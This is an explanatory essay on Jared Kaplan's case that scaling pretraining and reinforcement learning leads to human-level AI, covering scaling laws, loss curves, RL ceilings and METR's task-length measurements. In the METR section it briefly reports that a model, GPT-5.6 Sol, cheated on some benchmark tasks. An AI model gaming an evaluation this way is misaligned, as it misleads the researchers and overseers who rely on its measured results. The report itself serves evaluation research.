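# Jared Kaplan's case that scaling leads to human-level AI

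## Kaplan's talks and the scaling law for pretraining

Jared Kaplan is a theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and serves as its Chief Science Officer. He spent most of his career in academic physics and turned to AI around 2019. In 2020 he and Sam McCandlish led the study that produced the field's best-known equations for how language models improve with size. These equations, called scaling laws, are the basis of his claim that AI will reach human level by continuing a trend researchers can already measure. Anthropic raises money and sells products on the same expectation, so Kaplan has a commercial stake in the claim.

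Kaplan (2025) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to would-be founders at the start-up investor Y Combinator on 16 June 2025. An interview with The Guardian followed in December 2025, and an article with Anthropic's own training data in December 2026.

The talk has four steps:

1. Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces better models in a predictable way as developers add compute, data and model size.
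2. Reinforcement learning (RL), the second stage, shows similarly regular trends.
3. The resulting models can complete longer and longer tasks. The research organisation METR found that the length doubles about every seven months.
4. Little else is missing. Kaplan listed knowledge of the organisation a model works in, memory, and better ways of judging work that has no clear right answer, and thought that what remains may be "relatively simple".

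From there he expects "a kind of smooth curve" to human-level AI. The first step has the longest record and the most exact mathematics, and the other three depend on it.

In pretraining, a model processes a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kaplan gave the example of a speaker at a journal club, where some continuations of the sentence are likely but "elephant" is not. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

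Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the phrase "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss for a test text is the average over all its tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At one quarter, the loss would be 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss (2 and 4 in these two cases), so loss is also called log-perplexity.

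Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. In 2022 Anthropic showed crowdworkers pairs of replies from an early Claude, asked which was better, and trained the model to produce replies like the ones they chose. Developers have since added tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests. Pretraining loss does not measure any gains from reinforcement learning.

### The 2020 law and its correction

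Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with anywhere from several hundred to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. On logarithmic axes the losses fell along straight lines, which is the mark of a power law. For compute, the line was

L = (C_c / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C the compute spent on training, and C_c a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. The equation assumes plenty of data and the best model size for the budget.

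Because the exponent is small, lowering the loss takes large increases in compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. With the constant from the paper, one petaflop-day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) gives a loss of about 2.66, ten give 2.37, and a hundred give 2.11, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by a slightly smaller amount than the one before.

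The shape of the network mattered far less than its size. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth forty-fold, the loss changed by only a few percent. This is much of why AI companies came to prioritize spending on scale.

Enthusiasts tend to leave out the same paper's point that the trends must level off, because language is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. The paper's equations also contradict each other. Kaplan and his co-authors recommended increasing data so slowly with compute that the compute equation would eventually give a lower loss than the data could support. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a loss of about 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in compute. The million-fold example would halve a loss of 2.66 to 1.33, which is below that level, so on the paper's own estimate it shows how steep the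 line is but could not be carried out.

Two years later, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that the recommendation about data was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to learn how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. For ten times the compute, the 2020 advice was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2.

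They traced the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the training steps over time. The 2020 study used one schedule for all its models and took some measurements partway through, before the steps had become small. Those measurements made training on less data look worse than it is, which distorted the estimate of how much data a larger model needs. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

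As a test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks. This result led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Companies often train smaller models on much more text than the rule suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

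The Chinchilla equation is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the floor: the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because of the unpredictability of the text itself. Extra compute can only shrink the other two terms, so total loss falls more and more slowly as it nears E. That sounds discouraging, but Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance from the floor is the more meaningful number, and that a small reduction in it might bring a large improvement in what a model can do.

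The general pattern survived the correction. Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed power laws and found that small runs predict larger ones. Their balance also eases the contradiction in the earlier paper. If data grow as the square root of compute, the 2020 exponent for data (0.095) implies a loss that falls as C^−0.048, which is close to the 0.050 of the compute equation, so the two lines diverge much more slowly. But the 2020 equation, with its original constants and advice, was out of date within two years. Kaplan can only mean the general pattern when he says that the scaling laws have held.

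### Could anything show that the trend has ended?

Kaplan told the audience that the trends would probably continue for a good while longer, because they already spanned many orders of magnitude in 2019. This is a physicist's way of reasoning, and he compared the precision of the trends to that of physics and astronomy.

The interviewer then asked what empirical sign would convince Kaplan that the curve was changing, and he named none. He uses scaling laws mostly to find out whether a training run is broken, and if they seem to fail, his first thought is that "we've screwed up AI training in some way". The architecture may be wrong, or there may be a hidden bottleneck or a problem with numerical precision. Over the previous five years, he had often seen apparent failures turn out to be such mistakes.

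Taken strictly, this rules out any counterexample, because if loss stops falling, somebody must have made an error. It is still a sensible working habit, and it has some empirical content as long as researchers then find the error and the loss returns to the line once they fix it. It would count against Kaplan if loss stayed flat for a long time while several well-funded laboratories looked for the error and found nothing. He didn't offer that as a condition or say how long the search should last.

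Kaplan came closest to giving a deadline when the interviewer asked what the newly released Claude 4 would make possible over the next 12 months. He answered that "we'll be in trouble" if a better model took that long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 about five months after the talk. This is a very weak test of scaling, since a company can improve a model through reinforcement learning without any progress in pretraining.

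Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, had objected to such extrapolation in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Marcus wrote that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, like Moore's law for computer chips, and not universal laws like gravity. He also doubted that the measures that improve with scale capture genuine comprehension. He is plainly right that the laws are observations. Kaplan and colleagues said themselves that the laws still lacked a theoretical derivation, and that it remained to be checked whether lower loss brings better performance on tasks that matter. But we can't infer from Marcus's objection when the laws might stop holding, and Moore's law held for decades.

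In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters that month quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* that it was premature to declare this kind of scaling dead. They also argued that outsiders should defer less to industry leaders, because those who had promised continued scaling changed their story almost overnight. The public had no data at the time to check either story.

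### The loss curves of 2026

OpenAI released its loss figures two years later, on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's Chief Scientist, published them because he wanted AI developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress for safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR two days after their release, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

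Two straight lines fit the points, with a break in February 2026. Before the break, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the break and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

The flat part of the chart supports much of what the 2024 reports described, at least for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 on. GPT-4.5, the model that OpenAI had called Orion, is an exception. Its loss was about 0.876, against 0.904 for GPT-4o, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the data. So the bigger model did predict text better, as expected from a scaling law. OpenAI then returned to models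 with higher losses, such as o3, which was released two months later and had a loss of about 0.902.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the line bent for a mundane reason. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing capacity it had not been able to use. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. If gw is right, OpenAI's stall is a good example of what Kaplan described, an apparent failure of scaling caused by mistakes in training. It would also be a reason not to extend the steep line very far, because the gain from clearing a backlog comes only once. Over the whole period, the fall averages a little under 0.05 a year.

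The measurement also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz mentions that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Because the sample is all code, a company can also lower the score by putting more code into the training data without increasing scale.

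In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses, which also fall over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. The last three points on Anthropic's chart are unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model has a markedly lower loss, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

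Two laboratories reported lower losses in late 2026, so the claim that pretraining had reached its limit in 2024 looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's caution has held up better. Neither laboratory's chart tests the 2020 scaling law, however, because both plot loss against date. Raschka asked for a plot of loss against training FLOP, which would test it.

### Raw compute and effective compute

On the same day, McCandlish, Kaplan's partner in the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers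 only "most" models.

Outsiders had expected higher numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so a Claude model just under the limit used at most five times as much. By the 2020 equation, five times the compute lowers loss by about 8%. A fivefold increase in compute is small for three years in which models went from short answers to long pieces of independent work, and reinforcement learning can't explain the fall in pretraining loss. Better methods and better data must account for a good part of the improvement.

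Researchers handle this with effective compute, which is the raw amount of compute times a multiplier for better training methods. If a new method reaches with one unit of compute the loss that the old method reached with three, its multiplier is three. Kaplan's first step holds up well by this measure, since loss kept falling as effective compute grew. The evidence that loss falls because companies use ever more FLOP on each model is weaker, at least for Anthropic. OpenAI hasn't given compute figures for its 13 models, and part of its recent drop in loss may well come from much larger runs.

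In 2025, Kaplan estimated the yearly pace at "3x to 10x", a figure that combined better algorithms, more computing power and cheaper inference (running finished models). As a rough check, if effective compute grew by that much each year, the 2020 exponent implies that losses would fall by 5% to 11% a year. OpenAI's loss stood near 0.9 for most of the period, so it fell by about 2.5% a year before February 2026 and at a rate of about 17% a year afterwards. The average since GPT-3.5 is around 5%, equivalent to tripling effective compute every year, which is the bottom of Kaplan's range. (The exponent comes from web text and the losses from code, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.) Nesov guesses from the published curves that the new pretraining methods of 2026 alone were worth a factor of about three.

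Using effective compute makes the argument more accurate but harder to refute, because nobody can observe the multiplier directly. Researchers infer it from the loss a method achieves, so the claim that loss falls as effective compute rises is partly true by definition. The multiplier also changes with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or not at all in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and works like a fourfold increase in compute at 10²⁵. Some gains that seem to come from better ideas therefore also depend on scale, and a laboratory with little compute would never have seen them.

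Kaplan told the founders that AI had advanced because researchers had found a simple way to make it better and were "turning that crank", not because they are especially smart. The compute figures from his own company only partly fit this account. A company can buy more hardware, and the 2020 scaling law gives a fair idea of what it will get in return. The steady improvement in training methods is a separate trend with a shorter and less public record, and the scaling law gives no reason to expect it to continue.

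## Scaling reinforcement learning, and what pretraining loss leaves out

The second step in Kaplan's argument is that reinforcement learning (RL) also follows scaling laws. In RL, a model attempts a task, gets a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to the reward. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this stage, so the claim needs separate evidence. In the Y Combinator talk, Kaplan offered one chart, from experiments with a board game, and said people had been slow to focus on the result.

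### Training compute and playing strength in Hex

Andy Jones made the chart, working alone on cheap hardware. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and gets harder on a larger board, so Jones could vary the difficulty as well as the compute.

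Jones used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game purely by self-play. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network improves by learning from games played with the search, and a better network makes the search stronger. Jones trained about 200 networks, from a single neuron up to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play one another, 1,024 games per pair. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in all.

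He calculated Elo ratings from the results. In this system, also used in chess, the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Between random and perfect play, the best rating rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about 500 points for every tenfold increase. A player trained with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, but the slope was the same on every board, so results on small boards predicted results on larger ones.

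Jones credits Kaplan with suggesting a further analysis. A trained player can also get stronger by searching more positions before each move, so developers can use more compute in training or during play. Jones found that ten times more compute in training could replace about 15 times more compute during play. Today's reasoning models offer a similar choice, because they write out a chain of thought before answering, and a longer chain uses more compute.

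Jones warned that this smooth behaviour might be unique to Hex. Neumann and Gros's *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) later reported similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, so it isn't unique to Hex. But all three games have an exact winner, and a player can practise endlessly against an equally good opponent. A language model practises on a limited set of tasks, and for many of them no rule decides whether it has succeeded. The "remarkable straight lines" that Kaplan described also cover only the middle of the range. Each of Jones's training runs followed an S-curve, starting at random play and flattening out later, and no player can go beyond perfect play. The Hex results show that RL performance can improve smoothly with compute, but not where a language model would level off.

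### A ceiling in language models

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large systematic test on language models. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about 800 times as many as Jones used for training, and the chips were much faster. In most experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters made 16 attempts at each of a batch of maths problems, and a program checked the final answers. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

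They fitted the pass rate with an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the RL compute spent so far, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, about the value for the team's best method in one comparison, the model makes 20% of its gain by half of C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid, and 99% by ten times C_mid. On a straight line like the one for Hex, each tenfold increase in compute would add the same amount.

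The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and its pass rate levelled off near 0.65. An S-curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 0.645. A power law, the kind of equation that works for pretraining, predicted 1.0 from the same data, which would mean solving every problem. So RL was predictable, as Kaplan said, but it followed a curve that levels off rather than a power law.

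That ceiling belongs to one model, one training method and one set of problems, which the model went through many times. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of their method by using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its learning at first but also raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small model with a sixth of the RL compute. That last result connects the first two steps of Kaplan's argument, since a stronger pretrained model gets more out of RL. A company can therefore get past a plateau by changing the model or the method, but the equation doesn't predict how high the next ceiling will be.

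Researchers may not be able to predict a ceiling in RL performance, because the plateau typically appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most experiments, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). Before that point, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as an S-curve. Both gave reliable predictions in maths for up to twice the compute used for fitting, and less reliable ones in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' longest forecast also covered only a doubling of compute. Kaplan trusts the pretraining law because it spans many orders of magnitude, and he can't yet claim that range for RL.

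### Toby Ord's objection

Toby Ord, the philosopher who doubts the shape of OpenAI's loss curve, thinks RL is a far worse use of compute than pretraining. He makes the first part of his case in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative published in October 2025.

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. Late in training, when the model can already predict much of the text, each token still provides about 3 bits. In RL on a pass-or-fail task, the model has to write an entire attempt before it gets any feedback, and that feedback carries at most one bit. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million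 tokens, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. He puts the overall drop in information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

An attempt provides at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, it provides 0.47 bits on average, so making a competent model more reliable is even slower. Ord therefore expects RL to produce deep skill in the areas companies train on, but much less of the breadth that came with pretraining. He points out that DeepMind's Go program was superhuman at Go but couldn't have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe.

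Later that month, Ord examined how much of the progress came from longer thinking. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, with two charts of its scores on the AIME maths competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with a hundred times more compute for thinking, but only from about 33% to 66% with a hundred times more compute for RL training. The slope for RL is half as steep, so RL would need 10,000 times more compute to match what thinking achieves with 100 times more. Ord also estimated that when OpenAI first turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model, most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, and a smaller part from better answers at the same length. Longer answers add to a company's costs every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

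Scaling up RL at first added little to total training compute because companies were using so little RL. Khatri and colleagues note that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute, which no company could afford.

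The figure of a million is shaky. Ord assumed that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more thinking, and cited Jones as one of two sources. But Jones found that in Hex, ten times more RL training was worth 15 times more compute during play. At that rate, 100 times more training is worth 225 times more thinking, and the rest of Ord's calculation then gives about 50,000 times more RL. That is still out of reach for a company already spending as much on RL as on pretraining. Ord's comparison of slopes is a bigger problem for Kaplan. In OpenAI's charts, ten times more RL training was worth only about three times more thinking, compared with 15 times more compute in Hex. If Ord has read the charts correctly, Kaplan's example of Hex makes RL look much more productive than it was for language models.

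The best reply to the information argument starts from Ord's concession that bits per token only limit the most a model could learn from its training, and it may learn less. Knowing whether a solution works may also be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's forum comment. If pretraining has already given a model most of the skills it needs, RL only has to pick out the ones that work, which may not take much information. Longer thinking is also partly due to RL, because models couldn't make good use of very long chains of thought until RL had trained them to, though Ord's point about running costs still stands.

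The slopes come from one company's charts of one benchmark, with the compute figures removed. They also reflect the methods of 2024, and Khatri and colleagues showed that better methods can move the curve.

Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled. But Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began its steep fall four months later. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's capabilities index rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to about 161 for Mythos Preview in April, a gain that had previously taken around six months. Ord may well be right about how poorly RL scaled in 2024 and 2025, but his conclusion that AI would take longer to arrive looks wrong so far.

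### Same loss, different ability

In his article of December 2026, Kaplan himself stressed how much pretraining loss misses. He was answering a proposal by Pachocki that AI companies set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan compared the losses of several models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index:

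| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the ability index, though their losses differ by only 0.002. The index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so that gap equals about 17 months of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to RL, which is the natural explanation because o1 and o3 are reasoning models and GPT-4o isn't. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. A limit based on loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

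Kaplan concludes that pretraining loss indicates a model's minimum ability but not its maximum. A model that predicts text well has learned a lot, and its developers can bring that out with fairly little further training. But the loss doesn't indicate how much RL will add later, so a high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak.

Lower loss still means a better model when the later training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scored ten points higher. Even the floor is loose, though, because training on more code lowers the loss. A company can also raise its loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict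 ordinary text badly.

Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence, and most other methods as ways of "harnessing" it. His view is closer to Kaplan's than it sounds. He acknowledges that loss doesn't capture advances made outside pretraining. Khatri and colleagues' larger model gained more from RL, which fits Pachocki's view well. Still, if 22 points can come from harnessing, pretraining loss leaves out a large part of what a model can do.

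The AECI is Anthropic's own measure, but Epoch AI's public index, which uses a different mix of benchmarks, gives similar results for two of these models, with o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. A bigger weakness is that Kaplan's comparison doesn't include RL compute, so it shows that the second stage can add a lot of ability, but not that the gains follow a scaling law. It also doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of longer thinking. The Claude scores offer a hint. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, gained three points over 3.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gained another seven, which is roughly what Ord would expect.

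### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss was an unreliable guide to individual benchmarks even before reasoning models. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explained one reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a study of five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests. Loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the right answer, but the test score also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong choices.

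Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%, so it gets the question right. A better-trained model gives the right answer 40%, which lowers its loss on the question from 1.20 to 0.92. But if it gives one wrong answer 45%, it gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires knowing how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, which the scaling law for loss doesn't describe.

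Combining many benchmarks into one index evens out some of this noise. Epoch AI found that growth on its index nearly doubled in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

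The measured speed-up depends partly on how the index is built. Its points come from a statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150. Benchmarks also heavily test maths and coding, where companies concentrate RL because answers are easy to check. If Ord is right that RL adds depth without much breadth, the index overstates how much models have improved in general. But some acceleration seems real, and it supports Kaplan's claim that RL became a second source of progress. It fits less well with his "smooth curve", because the trend became about twice as steep within a year and no scaling law had predicted it.

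## Why the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling

Kaplan sorts the abilities that come out of pretraining and RL along two axes. The vertical axis is the range of things a system can handle. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play Go, would sit far below the bottom of this axis. Language models have moved up it by taking in images and other data as well as text. The horizontal axis is how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can do. Kaplan finds this axis more interesting, and he could cite METR's measurements showing that this length doubles every seven months.

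### How METR measures task length

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for the study behind that figure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Nearly all the tasks are in software and research. Sixty-six, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person 30 seconds or less. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, including fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). The last seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. A program scores every task.

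METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes:

p = σ(β (log h − log t))

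Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the study first appeared in March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Plotted against release date on a logarithmic scale, the horizons lie close to a straight line, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240).

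A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human newcomer an hour. Models usually finish them much faster. On some of METR's own coding problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI results matched the contractors' times.

### From one hour to a working month

A working month has about 167 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to month-long tasks takes log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 52 months, reaching mid-2029 if counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025. At four months per doubling, it takes 30 months, reaching August 2027. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031. The pace matters more than the starting point, because even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, the date would slip by 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the slower pace.

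Later measurements support the faster pace. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time was still about 196 days when measured from 2019, but it was 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The table gives some of the new estimates. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
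|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to that figure.

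By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take. In May it added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it declined to endorse any figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

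METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and covers much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 40 takes 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months at that rate, which is close to the 21 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the update. Two more doublings would bring the length to a working month, around mid-2027 at the recent pace or early 2028 at the old one.

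The doubling time is better established than any single model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) suggests in a March note that correcting for noisy task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

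Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. That makes the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet less impressive. But this unevenness can't explain the pace of 2025, because the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 was almost entirely above the 2-to-30-minute range, and each doubling still took under four months. A consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks could explain some of that pace.

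### Kaplan's guess about self-correction

After the talk, an audience member asked why task length should grow exponentially when, in the scaling laws, exponentially growing compute brings only steady, modest progress. Kaplan said he didn't know, and that METR's result was empirical. He guessed that long tasks depend on noticing and fixing mistakes. Noticing one or two more mistakes may not take much extra intelligence, but a model that does so might get twice as far before getting stuck.

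A simple model by Toby Ord makes the guess precise. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

P(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate, and the 50% horizon is the half-life, 0.69/λ. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. This curve has one adjustable number where METR's has two, and Ord judged that it fitted the 2025 data about equally well.

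Suppose that a model makes one serious error per hour of human work, and that any error it fails to catch ruins the task. If it catches none, its horizon is about 42 minutes. If it catches 90%, the failure rate falls to 0.1 per hour and the horizon rises to about 7 hours. At 95% the horizon is about 14 hours, and at 97.5% about 28. Going from 7 hours to 14 therefore takes a gain of five percentage points, while going from 14 to 28 takes only 2.5.

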